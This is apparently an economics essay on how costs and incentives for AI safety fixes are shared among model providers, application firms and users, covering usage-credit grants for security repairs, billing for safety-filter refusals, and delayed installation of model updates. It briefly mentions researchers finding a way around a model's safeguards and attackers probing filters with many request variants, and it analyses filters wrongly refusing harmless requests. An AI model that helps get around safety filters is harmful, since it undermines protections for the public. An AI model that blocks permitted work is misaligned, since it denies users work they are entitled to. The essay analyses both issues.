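A downstream firm that has fewer accidents has lower costs, which help it win sales from its rivals. Those sales are a gain for the firm, but for the industry they are partly a transfer between firms. In the example with two firms, the rival loses 25 cents for every dollar a firm gains by cutting its accident costs. With five closely competing firms, the rivals lose 73 cents.

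The firms therefore spend more on safety than they would if they agreed to maximise their joint profit. Under Tsoy's formulas, the excess is about 15 per cent for the two firms and 92 per cent for the five, if β is 1 and the provider adds nothing. More rivals also leave each firm with fewer sales over which to spread the cost of training. Each firm therefore aims for less safety as more firms enter, though still more than the level that would maximise joint profit.

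If the measure also includes the benefit to buyers, the two firms invest too little in safety and the five still invest too much. Neither this measure nor the narrower one counts people harmed by accidents, such as strangers who receive forged confirmations, so these results don't show that the public gets too much safety. When Tsoy adds uncompensated harm to consumers in an appendix, the best level of safety can rise or fall, because a safer model has lower costs and so sells more, which gives it more chances to fail.

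He assumes that downstream firms are identical, which leaves out small agencies that cannot afford any training of their own. He also assumes that extra safety data never makes the model less useful, which rules out false refusals. He excludes catastrophic harm and considers only smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more data. His main results assume that the provider is not liable for accidents. He doesn't test these results against real contracts, so they are better evidence of an incentive's direction than of its size.

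### What a usage credit costs and what it is worth

Firms also pay for AI with usage credits, and how a customer got its credits affects the provider's incentive to fix faults. A customer that buys credits pays in advance, so if it leaves because of a fault, it may lose any balance the provider won't refund. This weakens the customer's threat to leave and gives the provider less reason to fix the fault quickly. A provider may also grant credits as a subsidy for work it wants others to do, or as compensation, for example when a safety filter interrupts a request the customer has paid for. Unlike a subsidy, compensation gives the provider an incentive to make repairs, because each failure costs it something.

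The announced value of a grant usually overstates what it costs the giver. Suppose a provider gives the travel application firm $10,000 of credit for tokens that cost $4,000 to generate. If the firm would not otherwise have bought those tokens, the grant costs the provider $4,000. The firm gains less than $10,000, because it did not think the tokens were worth their price. If the firm has nobody to do the work and lets the credit expire, the grant has no effect and costs the provider nothing.

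A $10,000 grant of usage credits is worth as much as cash only if the firm can spend it on tokens it would have bought anyway. The firm then saves $10,000, which it can use to pay an engineer, and the provider loses $10,000 of sales. A provider that wants extra safety work will try to prevent this by restricting how the credits can be used, but that also stops the firm from freeing up cash for wages.

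Credits restricted to computing may not be enough to get a repair made, because computing is often a small part of the bill. For example, a repair might need $10,000 of computing, $30,000 of engineers' time and $20,000 of retesting, and be worth $40,000 to the firm. A cash grant of $25,000 would reduce the firm's cost to $35,000 and get the repair made. Even a $1 million restricted credit would only cover the $10,000 of computing, leaving the firm to pay $50,000, which is more than the repair is worth to it.

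*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) studies computing subsidies in a game with one provider and two competing firms that fine-tune its model. The city of Beijing, for example, has committed 100 million yuan a year to such subsidies. The firms in the game pay for the provider's computing and for preparing their own data, which can take a lot of skilled work. One AI legal assistant needed a set of about 30,000 questions that lawyers, other specialists and engineers refined over six months.

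In Qian and colleagues' game-theoretic model, a computing subsidy benefits consumers only when the cost of computing or preparing data is relatively low. Policies that strengthen price competition help only when those costs are relatively high, while policies that strengthen quality competition always help. As computing gets cheaper, consumers gain even without a subsidy, and a previously ineffective subsidy may start to help them. Qian and colleagues measure consumer benefit from price and quality, so their result supports subsidizing safety updates only to the extent that buyers value safety as part of quality.

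### Anthropic's credits for software security

The largest documented test of granted credits is Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a programme to find and repair security flaws in widely used software. Anthropic had found that its model Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding such flaws and working out how to exploit them, and it expected other developers' models to catch up soon, possibly without safeguards. It therefore withheld the model from general release and gave selected defenders early access. The flaws are in ordinary programs, such as browsers and operating systems, rather than in AI models. But here too, one company supplies the AI and others have to build, test and install the repairs.

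In April 2026, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for Mythos Preview to its launch partners and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The launch partners included Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The credits were to cover "substantial usage" during a research preview, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At those prices, $100 million would buy 800 billion output tokens. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations.

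In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new participating organisations but did not announce a new sum for credits. On 6 October, Anthropic moved existing members to a tier of a wider access programme for security professionals. Its announcements do not state how much credit participants have used or what the computing cost.

The best figures on repairs come from a separate part of the effort, in which Anthropic itself scans open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change. The people who maintain these projects are often volunteers. On 22 May 2026, Anthropic's public dashboard showed 1,596 flaws reported to maintainers and 97 repaired, or 6 per cent, according to a copy of its text posted by the security website Openwall (2026). On 2 November, the dashboard showed 5,087 reported and 629 repaired, or about 12 per cent (Anthropic, 2026). The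 repaired share had doubled, but the number of reports without a known repair had grown from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

The growth since May is approximate because the November count leaves out many duplicates that Anthropic had earlier counted as separate reports, as its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains. Some reports also need no repair. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an independent check and warns that these may include false alarms. VulnCheck, a security company, describes a case in which five reported findings amounted to one real vulnerability. Maintainers also sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it, so Anthropic may miss the repair.

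In its May update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 flaws of high or critical severity, of which maintainers had repaired 75. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days they normally get before details become public, but Anthropic still considered the low number a problem. Finding flaws had become easy, while checking, reporting and repairing them still depended on people. Serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time.

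Firms with their own engineers fixed vulnerabilities faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers of another Anthropic tool, Claude Security, used it to fix more than 2,100 in three weeks. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to these businesses fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which free computing helps most where somebody is already paying for the rest of the work. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the groups had different software, tools and ways of counting.

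The dashboard also cannot show what the $100 million achieved, because it leaves out repairs that partners made to their own products. By May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software, but Anthropic did not give the total repaired. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* objected that almost none of the reported flaws had been patched and that the company was asking outsiders to trust figures they could not check. Anthropic had a reason to withhold details of unrepaired flaws, since attackers could use them, but publishing the total number of repairs would help attackers much less.

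Credits may cover more of the work as models take over some of the engineering. Zemlin (2026) reports in *Introducing Project Glasswing* that Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading maintainer of the Linux operating system, was at first sceptical of AI-written patches but later called some of them "pretty good". Zemlin heads the Linux Foundation, which benefits from the programme, and he argues that free access is the only way to get maintainers to adopt these AI tools widely. But free access does not give maintainers more time, and someone still has to decide whether a report is real and whether the proposed patch breaks anything else.

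In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced the company's next grant, which was again in credits. Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source projects. This time the stated purposes included repairing known flaws, as well as automating repairs and making software resistant to whole classes of attack. Such a grant could help an organisation that already employs engineers get more repairs from each of them, but it would do much less for a volunteer with no spare time.

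Other funders have offered money or staff time. In March, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security from seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together* describes a further $5.5 million in Microsoft cloud credits and funding for training and expertise. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to widening access to Daybreak, its security programme. According to The DropTimes' *OpenAI Includes Open-Source Maintainers in $1 Billion Daybreak Access Commitment*, organisations state on the application form whether they need access, funding or both.

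## Who pays when a safety filter blocks a request

When a safety filter blocks a harmless request, somebody loses money, time or a good answer. Suppose the application firm behind the travel chatbot runs it on Claude Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's models. A traveller asks which malaria tablets to take to Ghana, and the chatbot sends her question to the model with a 100,000-token file of health and visa rules. A filter meant to stop people from making biological weapons blocks the request.

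The provider bears part of the cost if it charges nothing for the blocked request, because it loses the sale and has already used some computing power. The application firm bears part of it if it pays for the blocked request and then pays for a second model to answer the same question. Billing rules determine how the two firms split the cost, but under any split the traveller may get a weaker model's answer, a late answer or no answer.

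Anthropic's *Pricing* lists no separate charge for running the filters, so all customers pay for them through the price of tokens, including those whose requests have nothing to do with forbidden subjects. A platform that sold filtering separately would charge only the firms that wanted it, but a firm could then save money by declining it.

### The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately set its filters to block some requests it knew were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than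 for any earlier launch.

There was also a commercial reason for sending every biology and cybersecurity topic to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It let Anthropic release Fable 5 sooner for everything else, according to *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a guide for developers (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026). People who worked in those two fields got weaker answers so that others could have the new model earlier.

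On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using either model. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

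The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells Claude through its cloud. They had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic had to build the fix. Anthropic objected that the finding was narrow and that less capable models already on sale could do the same things. It argued that the government would halt almost all new releases if it applied that standard to the whole industry.

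Firms further down the chain had little information. Vercel, which runs a gateway that gives developers access to AI models, told customers in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know if or when access would return. An application firm that had built on Fable 5 in the model's first three days had to move its product to another model and retest it.

Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Models News* (2026) reported that Anthropic was offering prorated refunds to people who had upgraded their plans between 9 and 14 June, provided they cancelled by 20 June. This account is second-hand, so the terms are uncertain. Apple decides on refunds for plans bought through its App Store, according to a general Anthropic help page. A subscription refund would not cover the cost of a business's retesting, and whether the business could claim more depended on its contract.

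The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after switching it off. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration.

By then Anthropic had trained a stricter filter aimed at the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the filter blocks this technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. It did not say how many more. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong against attacks, which does not show how often they block harmless work. Tom's Hardware objected that a filter tuned to one known technique does nothing against techniques nobody has found yet.

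While the order stood, Anthropic earned nothing from new use of Fable 5, so it had a strong reason to accept a filter that blocked too much if that brought the model back sooner. Programmers whose harmless requests now went to Opus 4.8 bore much of the burden of that choice, although they also got Fable 5 back for the rest of their work.

### The bill for a blocked request

Anthropic's filters check a request before the model answers and keep checking while it writes. A block can therefore come before any output or after the customer has received part of an answer.

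Under the current rules in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a customer always pays for a midstream block, including all the input and any output the model had already sent. An early block is free if the filter flags the request as a suspected cyberattack or general breach of the usage policy, or gives no category. But the customer pays for the input if the filter flags suspected biological harm, work on a competing AI model, or an attempt to make the model write out its private reasoning. Every blocked request counts towards the rate limit, which caps how much the customer can send in a given time.

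The application firm can then send the request to a second model, which Anthropic calls fallback. The firm pays the second model's normal rates, plus any charge for the refusal. In most of Anthropic's own apps, biology questions go to Claude Opus 5 and cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Firms that build their own products have to set up fallback themselves.

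The table shows what the application firm would pay for the malaria question in each case. A full answer is 2,000 tokens long, and a midstream block comes after 1,000. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list Fable 5.1 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 each cost $5 for input and $25 for output. The bills follow from these prices, assuming the second model starts again from the beginning and uses the same number of tokens.

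| What happens | Fable 5.1 | Second model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 answers | $1.10 | none | $1.10 |
| Early block, free category, no retry | $0 | none | $0 |
| Early block, free category, retry | $0 | $0.55 | $0.55 |
| Early block, charged category, no retry | $1.00 | none | $1.00 |
| Early block, charged category, retry | $1.00 | $0.55 | $1.55 |
| Midstream block, no retry | $1.05 | none | $1.05 |
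| Midstream block, retry | $1.05 | $0.55 | $1.60 |

The question is about malaria, which counts as biology, so the firm pays $1.55 for a weaker model's answer, 41 per cent more than Fable 5.1's answer would have cost. If the filter had mistaken the question for a cyberattack, the firm would have paid 55 cents for an answer from a model in the same price class. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If the same rules apply to it, the charges in the Fable column would fall by a fifth.

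Blocked requests for the model's private reasoning can be the most wasteful, because Anthropic recommends no second model for them. A common cause is an instruction to fill in a scratchpad before answering, which many developers write without intending to copy anything. If the application firm's standing text contained such an instruction, the firm could pay $1.00 for each blocked 100,000-token request and get no answer until someone rewrote the instruction. The firm might not notice at first, because a refusal arrives as a successful response and ordinary error monitoring does not catch it.

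### Fallback credit in long conversations

In a long conversation, switching to a second model can cost far more than the refusal. A customer can store a processed copy of the conversation, called a cache, and pay a reduced rate to reuse it with each new message. Each model needs its own cache, so the second model has to process and store the whole conversation again, at a higher rate than for ordinary input.

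*Fallback credit* removes this extra charge, so the customer pays as though the conversation had been on the second model from the start. It is a discount on a single retry, and the customer cannot spend it on anything else, unlike usage credits that they buy or receive as a grant.

Suppose Fable 5.1 has already cached the traveller's 100,000 tokens. Reading them costs 2.5 cents, and a normal answer brings the total to 12.5 cents. If a filter blocks the next message, storing the conversation for five minutes with Opus 4.8 would cost 62.5 cents, and its answer would cost another 5 cents. The credit cuts the storage charge to 5 cents. A firm that fails to claim it therefore loses 57.5 cents, 23 times the 2.5 cents it pays for a charged early refusal.

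According to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, a firm gets the credit only if it retries within five minutes, from the same account and workspace, on a model that Anthropic permits. For Fable 5.1, that means Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. The instructions, messages and tools must exactly match those in the blocked request. There is no credit for batches, which are large sets of requests that customers submit for later processing, or after a refusal by Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model. Bricken and colleagues add that a blocked request earns a credit only if it already had a cache.

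A firm that uses Anthropic's automatic retry or its software library gets the credit without further work. A firm that writes its own retry must meet the conditions itself. It cannot do this if the block comes after the model has used tools on Anthropic's servers and the request required a fixed output format, because neither permitted form of retry works in that case. The firm then has to give up the credit and pay for the tools again. Web searches cost $10 per 1,000, so repeating 20 searches would cost another 20 cents.

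Customers of Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, can get the credit too, but they need the software library or their own code to retry a request because they cannot use the automatic retry on Anthropic's servers. AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)* explains that a credit issued on Bedrock works only on Bedrock, and that if Bedrock fails to issue one, the response contains an empty field instead of an error. A firm that does not check the field could pay the higher price without noticing.

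Anthropic's rules on which refusals are free apply on every platform. If a cloud firm's fee is a percentage of sales, the firm also earns nothing from a free refusal, even when the request ran on its machines, and it has no control over the filter that caused the loss.

### What the user gets instead

Users often cannot tell that a filter has affected their request. Anthropic's own apps tell users when the model has switched and show which one answered, according to a company statement quoted by Constellation Research. Other companies decide what to show in their own products. In Cursor, a code editor that offers Claude, users could see a switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 only in their usage or billing records, according to the support forum thread *Is there any indication within Cursor when Fable 5 falls back*.

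Anthropic returns the name of the model that answered, so an application firm could tell its customers. But the firm may prefer not to advertise that a customer who chose the better model got another one. A user who does not know about the switch is less likely to complain about the filter, and complaints are one way a provider learns of its mistakes.

One false refusal can also affect later answers. After a refusal, Anthropic's automatic retry usually sends later messages in the conversation straight to the second model for about an hour. This saves the firm from paying for repeated, predictable refusals. But if the traveller next asks about trains from Accra, which no filter would block, the weaker model will probably answer that too.

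### Free refusals and charged refusals

Anthropic changed its billing rules several times in 2026. An earlier guide from Anthropic told developers that they would pay for output up to the point of refusal. The later changes, most of which appear in Anthropic's release notes, were:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Early refusals become free on Anthropic's own service |
| 9 June | Fable 5 launches with free early refusals and fallback credit |
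| 24 July | The automatic retry can choose a second model by type of refusal |
| 24 September | Charges resume for early refusals in three categories, on all platforms |
| 7 October | Haiku 5.5 launches without fallback credit |

A free refusal is rather like a warranty. Customers cannot see how hard Anthropic works to make its filter accurate, which creates moral hazard. But if early refusals are free, each mistaken block of the 100,000-token request reduces Anthropic's revenue from $1.10 to 55 cents, or to nothing if the customer does not retry. That gives the company a reason to make fewer mistakes.

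Charging for the refusal reverses this. Anthropic then receives $1.55 when the filter is wrong and the customer retries, 45 cents more than it would have received for a correct decision. Some of that pays for extra computing, and customers who meet too many false refusals will leave, so Anthropic does not necessarily gain from its errors, but it no longer has a billing incentive to correct them.

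The argument for charging is that free refusals also help attackers. Someone who wants to get around a filter can send thousands of variations of a request and see which ones pass. If the failures cost nothing, only the rate limit slows the search. Anthropic says it made the September change to disrupt attempts to get around its safeguards at scale. As of September 2026, it charges in the categories where it measures "low volumes of false positives", and it says the list may change as it keeps measuring.

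The choice of categories partly fits that explanation. Early cybersecurity blocks are still free, and Anthropic admitted in June that its new cybersecurity filter would stop more harmless work. The company also changed its biology filter after Fable 5's return, and says this substantially reduced false refusals. But it has not published the error rates behind the billing rule in its documentation, so customers cannot check them.

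Even when a filter has a low error rate, harmless users can receive most of the charges for blocked requests. Suppose a filter checks a million biology requests, of which 1,000 come from attackers. If it blocks 95 per cent of the attacks and 0.1 per cent of the harmless requests, it refuses 950 attacks and 999 harmless requests, so harmless users receive just over half of the charges. Their share grows as attacks become rarer.

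The charge also depends on the length of the request rather than its danger. A 500-token probe of Fable 5.1 costs half a cent, so an attacker could make 10,000 attempts for $50. Fifty blocked questions like the traveller's would also cost the application firm $50. That amount will not stop a determined attacker, though the charge may discourage very large searches or those that need long prompts.

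An attacker who types his attempts into the travel chatbot pays nothing, because the bill goes to the application firm. That gives the firm a reason to watch for abuse, which may be useful because it can often tell its users apart when the provider cannot. A small firm without the staff to do this will have a higher bill.

Two of the three charged categories protect Anthropic's business at least as much as they protect the public. One covers work on competing AI models, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict, and the other covers attempts to copy the model's reasoning. Copying could still matter for safety, since a copy might lack the original's safeguards. But charging for these refusals means that developers with harmless machine-learning projects can end up paying to protect Anthropic from competitors.

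Security teams and life-science researchers with harmless requests can avoid some of these blocks by applying to Anthropic for verification. If they succeed, they get filters better suited to their work. This helps a laboratory that expects to ask about biology every day, but a travel firm whose customers occasionally mention malaria is unlikely to apply.

A provider could also give each account a monthly allowance of free refusals. If the allowance were 100, a firm that had 20 legitimate requests refused would pay nothing, and the provider would bear the cost of those mistakes. An attacker who made 10,000 blocked attempts would pay for 9,900 of them. But the attacker could avoid the charge by spreading the attempts over 100 accounts, so the allowance would work only if the provider made new accounts expensive or difficult to open.

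## Why released updates are not installed

Anthropic could change Fable 5's filters without any action from its customers, but many other safety updates have no effect until a customer acts. A provider *releases* an update when it makes the update available, and a downstream firm *installs* the update when its own product starts using it. Until then, the product keeps a fault that already has a fix, even where the law requires the seller to supply that fix.

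The gap between an update's release and its installation depends on how the update is delivered. There is no gap when the provider changes its own servers, because the customer has nothing to install. OpenAI, for example, checks requests for signs of cyberattacks and can return an error in the middle of an answer to organisations whose data it does not retain.

Retraining usually produces a new model version with a new name, and a product keeps using the old version until someone changes its settings. Sellers encourage firms to rely on a version staying the same. On Azure, Microsoft promises that the weights of a generally available model stay fixed and that its security patches to the surrounding software do not affect the model's answers. A fix that needs retraining therefore reaches only the firms that move to the new version.

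Some model names, however, let the provider switch a product to a new model without any action by the product's owner. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company changed the model behind the name "chat-latest" on 24 November 2026, and every product that used the name got the new model. OpenAI recommends other models for products in regular use.

The provider of a downloaded open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but only the people who hold the old copies can replace them.

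Pinning a version keeps the model the same, but the filters around it may still change. The travel application firm could pin its chatbot to one version and still find that a new filter blocks its customers' questions. It would also miss any improvements the provider trained into later versions.

### What an update can break

A careful firm has good reasons to pin its chatbot to one version of a model. Its staff have written the chatbot's instructions to suit that version, connected the chatbot to booking software that expects answers in a certain format, and tested the whole product. A new version can follow the instructions differently, produce answers the booking software can't read, or make the earlier test results unreliable.

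Some failures are obvious. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists three settings that newer models no longer accept, including "temperature", which controls how much answers vary between attempts. Suppose the chatbot runs on Claude Opus 4.5 with a low temperature for consistent answers. Anthropic will retire that model on 22 January 2027 and recommends Opus 5.5 instead. If the application firm changes the model's name but leaves the temperature setting in place, every request will fail. Its engineers would notice at once and could fix the problem in minutes.

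Changes in behaviour that produce no error are harder to catch. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same programming problems. The share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52 per cent to 10 per cent, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. A person could delete the marks, but a product that ran the code automatically would have stopped working. These models are old, and neither the paper nor the sellers' policy pages give a failure rate for current ones.

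A firm can also lose its own safety work when a model is retired. OpenAI retires a customer's fine-tuned model together with the model it is based on. It is also closing its self-service fine-tuning, and existing customers cannot start new training jobs after 6 January 2027. Eight days later, OpenAI will withdraw GPT-4o from its service for developers. If the application firm had trained GPT-4o to refuse forged confirmations, it would have to repeat the training on another model before the fine-tuning deadline or get the same behaviour from written instructions and its own filter.

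The work often passes further down the chain. Make, a company whose customers build automated workflows, warned them in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date. It named replacements but left customers to find the affected workflows, switch models and check the workflows again.

Waiting a month also lets a firm avoid the faults that other firms find by installing the update first. This is free riding, and if every firm does it, nobody tests the update in real use.

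Some users prefer the old version because it has weaker safeguards. OpenAI restored GPT-4o to ChatGPT after subscribers asked for more time to switch, then announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), about 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose it every day. They disliked the newer model partly because of its added guardrails, which screened for health concerns and discouraged the close relationships some of them had formed with GPT-4o. These were consumers, but a downstream firm with customers like them would lose sales by installing the safer model.

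It is harder to tell how long businesses wait. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Sonnet from its own service in July 2025, but AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* shows that Amazon's Bedrock service kept it on sale in some regions until November 2026, 16 months later. These dates don't show how many firms still used it.

### When most of the benefit goes to outsiders

Suppose installing an update would cost the application firm $50,000, mostly for retesting. The update would save the firm $30,000 in complaints and lost customers, and save strangers $80,000 in fraud losses. The total benefit of $110,000 is more than twice the cost, but the firm would lose $20,000 by installing, so it keeps the old version.

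The provider could change this by sharing the cost. If the provider pays a fraction s, the firm pays $50,000 × (1 − s) and will install the update if that is no more than $30,000. The provider must therefore pay at least 40 per cent, or $20,000.

The law could instead make the firm liable for part of the $80,000 harm to strangers. The firm would then install the update if it expected to pay at least $20,000, or a quarter of that harm. If it would have to compensate only one victim in five, it would expect to pay $16,000 and still not install.

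The provider may also be liable, and the effect then depends on whom it must compensate. If it owes strangers the full $80,000, it gains by paying the application firm $20,000 to install the update. But if it must reimburse half of the application firm's own losses, the firm has less reason to install, because installation saves it only $15,000. The firm would then install only if the provider paid 70 per cent of the cost.

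A provider has reason to pay $20,000 only if the installation is worth that much to it. If 500 of its customers were in the same position, the payments would total $10 million. Some customers would have installed the update anyway but could claim otherwise to get the money.

### Releases and installations on different schedules

The same conflict affects how often vendors release patches and how often firms install them. *Security Patch Management* (Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Zhang, 2008) models this with one vendor and one firm. Each can act on a fixed schedule or in response to events, such as the discovery of a serious fault. The vendor chooses its policy first, and the firm then chooses its own.

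In a model where a vendor releases patches and a firm installs them, their combined losses are lowest when releases and installations happen together. A patch released between installation dates protects nobody until the firm installs it, and an installation date with no new patch is no use. When the two sides decide separately, however, each may keep a regular schedule that doesn't match the other's.

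A simpler, invented example shows why the schedules drift apart. Each month brings new faults, and each month's faults cost the provider $2,000 and the application firm $2,000 for every month they remain in the product. The provider spends $1,000 per release on this customer, because it spreads the development cost over many others. The firm spends $49,000 per installation. If a side pays F each time, loses h per month on each month's faults and acts every T months, its average monthly cost is

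F/T + hT/2

This is lowest when T = √(2F/h). The provider would therefore prefer an update every month, and the firm one every seven months. Together they spend $50,000 per update and lose $4,000, so the best interval for the pair is five months.

| Arrangement | Provider's preferred interval | Application firm's preferred interval |
|---|---|---|
| Each side pays its own costs | 1 month | 7 months |
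| Provider reimburses half of the firm's losses | 0.8 months | 9.9 months |
| Provider pays $24,000 of each installation | 5 months | 5 months |

When the provider reimburses the firm's losses, their schedules move further apart, because the provider loses more from each fault and wants to release updates faster, while the firm loses less and waits longer to install them. Sharing the installation cost brings the schedules together, because the provider takes into account the work each release causes and the firm pays for less of it.

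The provider would not agree to the last arrangement without compensation. Compared with updating every seven months, the provider loses about $2,900 a month and the application firm gains $4,000. If the firm paid $3,500 a month more for access, both would be better off.

In their fuller model, Cavusoglu and colleagues similarly find that sharing costs can be enough to align the schedules and reach the best outcome, while liability alone cannot unless the schedules already match. They also show that a vendor can design a cost-sharing contract that works when the two sides have different information, which helps with customers who exaggerate their costs. However, they model only one vendor and one firm, whereas an AI model provider releases the same version to thousands of customers, and no single interval will suit them all.

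### Paying for losses or paying for installation

August and Tunca (2011) added the harm that one customer's delay does to others. In the software they had in mind, an attack can spread from one unpatched computer to the next, so a user who skips a patch puts other users at risk. August summarises the analysis in *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, which compares three rules:

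- **Loss liability:** the vendor compensates users for some or all of their losses from a zero-day attack, one that exploits a fault before a patch exists.
- **Patch liability:** the vendor compensates users for the cost of installing a patch when someone finds the fault before attackers use it.
- **Security standards:** the law requires a certain level of security when the vendor develops the software.

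Loss liability mostly makes society worse off in this model. It sometimes leads the vendor to invest more in security, but the vendor also raises prices to limit how many users it might have to compensate. As a result, people who would have benefited from the software go without it. August recommends standards where zero-day attacks are unlikely, because vendors there have too little reason to make secure products. Where such attacks are more likely, he recommends sharing the cost of patching, which gets more users to install patches.

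August suggests that a vendor could give a discount to customers who agree to install patches promptly. The vendor of a hosted AI model could easily check that they do, since every request specifies the model version. The application firm could pay a lower token price if it moved to each corrected version within, say, 30 days.

In *The Effect of Liability and Patch Release on Software Security*, Kim, Chen and Mukhopadhyay (2011) studied a vendor without competitors and found that the value of liability depends heavily on how much losses differ between customers. Releasing patches can improve welfare whether or not losses differ, if the patches are cheap for customers to install, cheap for the vendor to develop, or both.

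AI products are least likely to meet the condition that updates be cheap to install. An ordinary security patch usually does not change the rest of a program, but retraining can change any answer the model gives, so the application firm may need to retest functions unrelated to the fault. An unpatched chatbot also does not infect others the way unpatched software can, so August and Tunca's case for helping users to patch applies to AI mainly when an unpatched product harms third parties.

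### What four sellers do with old versions

Model sellers eventually end customers' choice to stay on an old version by withdrawing it. Retirement dates follow a calendar and can have little to do with safety. Anthropic retires models to free capacity for new ones, usually about a year after release. A fault found in the first month could therefore stay in a product pinned to that model for most of the year.

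The table lists the sellers' usual terms, as published between May and December 2026. AWS's *Model lifecycle* introduced separate terms for models added to Bedrock on or after 7 September.

| Seller | If the customer does nothing by the retirement date | Minimum notice | Surcharge for the old version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure, standard service | The product moves to the replacement, unless the customer has turned this off | 60 days | None listed |
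| Bedrock, models from before 7 September | Requests fail | 6 months | Possible after 3 months |
| Bedrock, later models | Requests fail | 6 months or 45 days | None listed |
| OpenAI | Requests fail | 6 months; 3 for specialised models | None listed |
| Anthropic | Requests fail | 60 days | None listed |

Preview models, which sellers offer for early testing, get less notice. OpenAI may retire one after about two weeks.

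Azure offers customers three settings. A product can switch to a new model version when Microsoft makes that version the default, switch only when its current version retires, or never switch and stop working on the retirement date. Automatic updating is the default, according to Varshney (2026), a moderator who answers customers' questions for Microsoft. A firm that never looks at the setting therefore gets the new model, whereas on the other three services its product would fail. Azure customers who reserve computing capacity must switch manually.

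Raising the price of an old model can also push customers to move to a newer one. For earlier models on Bedrock, the model provider may charge more during the last months before retirement. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* lists a separate price for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in this period. Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer* gives that price as $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, twice the standard price of the newer Claude Sonnet 5.

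Even a small surcharge can work, because a retirement date leaves the firm to decide only when to install, not whether. Suppose the application firm sends a billion input tokens and receives 200 million output tokens in three months. Staying on Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost it $6,000 more than using Sonnet 5. Delaying a $50,000 installation by three months would save only about $1,000 in interest at 8 per cent a year, so the firm should install early if its engineers are free. A firm with a tenth of the usage would pay only $600 extra and might as well wait. The surcharge also gives the model provider, which sets the higher price, a reason to welcome the delay.

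The choice of seller affects how long a firm can delay an update. Anthropic gave customers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 two months' notice and retired it from its own service on 30 November 2026, but AWS lists the model until 8 April 2027. Microsoft listed a retirement date of 14 October 2026 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, three months before OpenAI's own date of 14 January 2027. An application firm can sometimes keep an old version by buying it from another seller, so a provider's own deadline doesn't bind every product that uses its model.

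Published availability and notice periods for AI models are not always reliable. Microsoft's policy is to keep generally available models for 18 months, but its retirement schedule gives several recent ones, including GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, only about 12. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, but it gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. It allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons but gave no reason in this case. Large customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date, because OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity that keeps it running.

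None of the four policies offers to pay for a customer's retesting. At most, they offer help in kind. Microsoft provides tools for comparing models, and OpenAI's coding assistant can rewrite a customer's code for the recommended replacement. This lowers the installation cost, but the customer still has to decide whether the new model's answers are good enough.

### When a forced update is faulty

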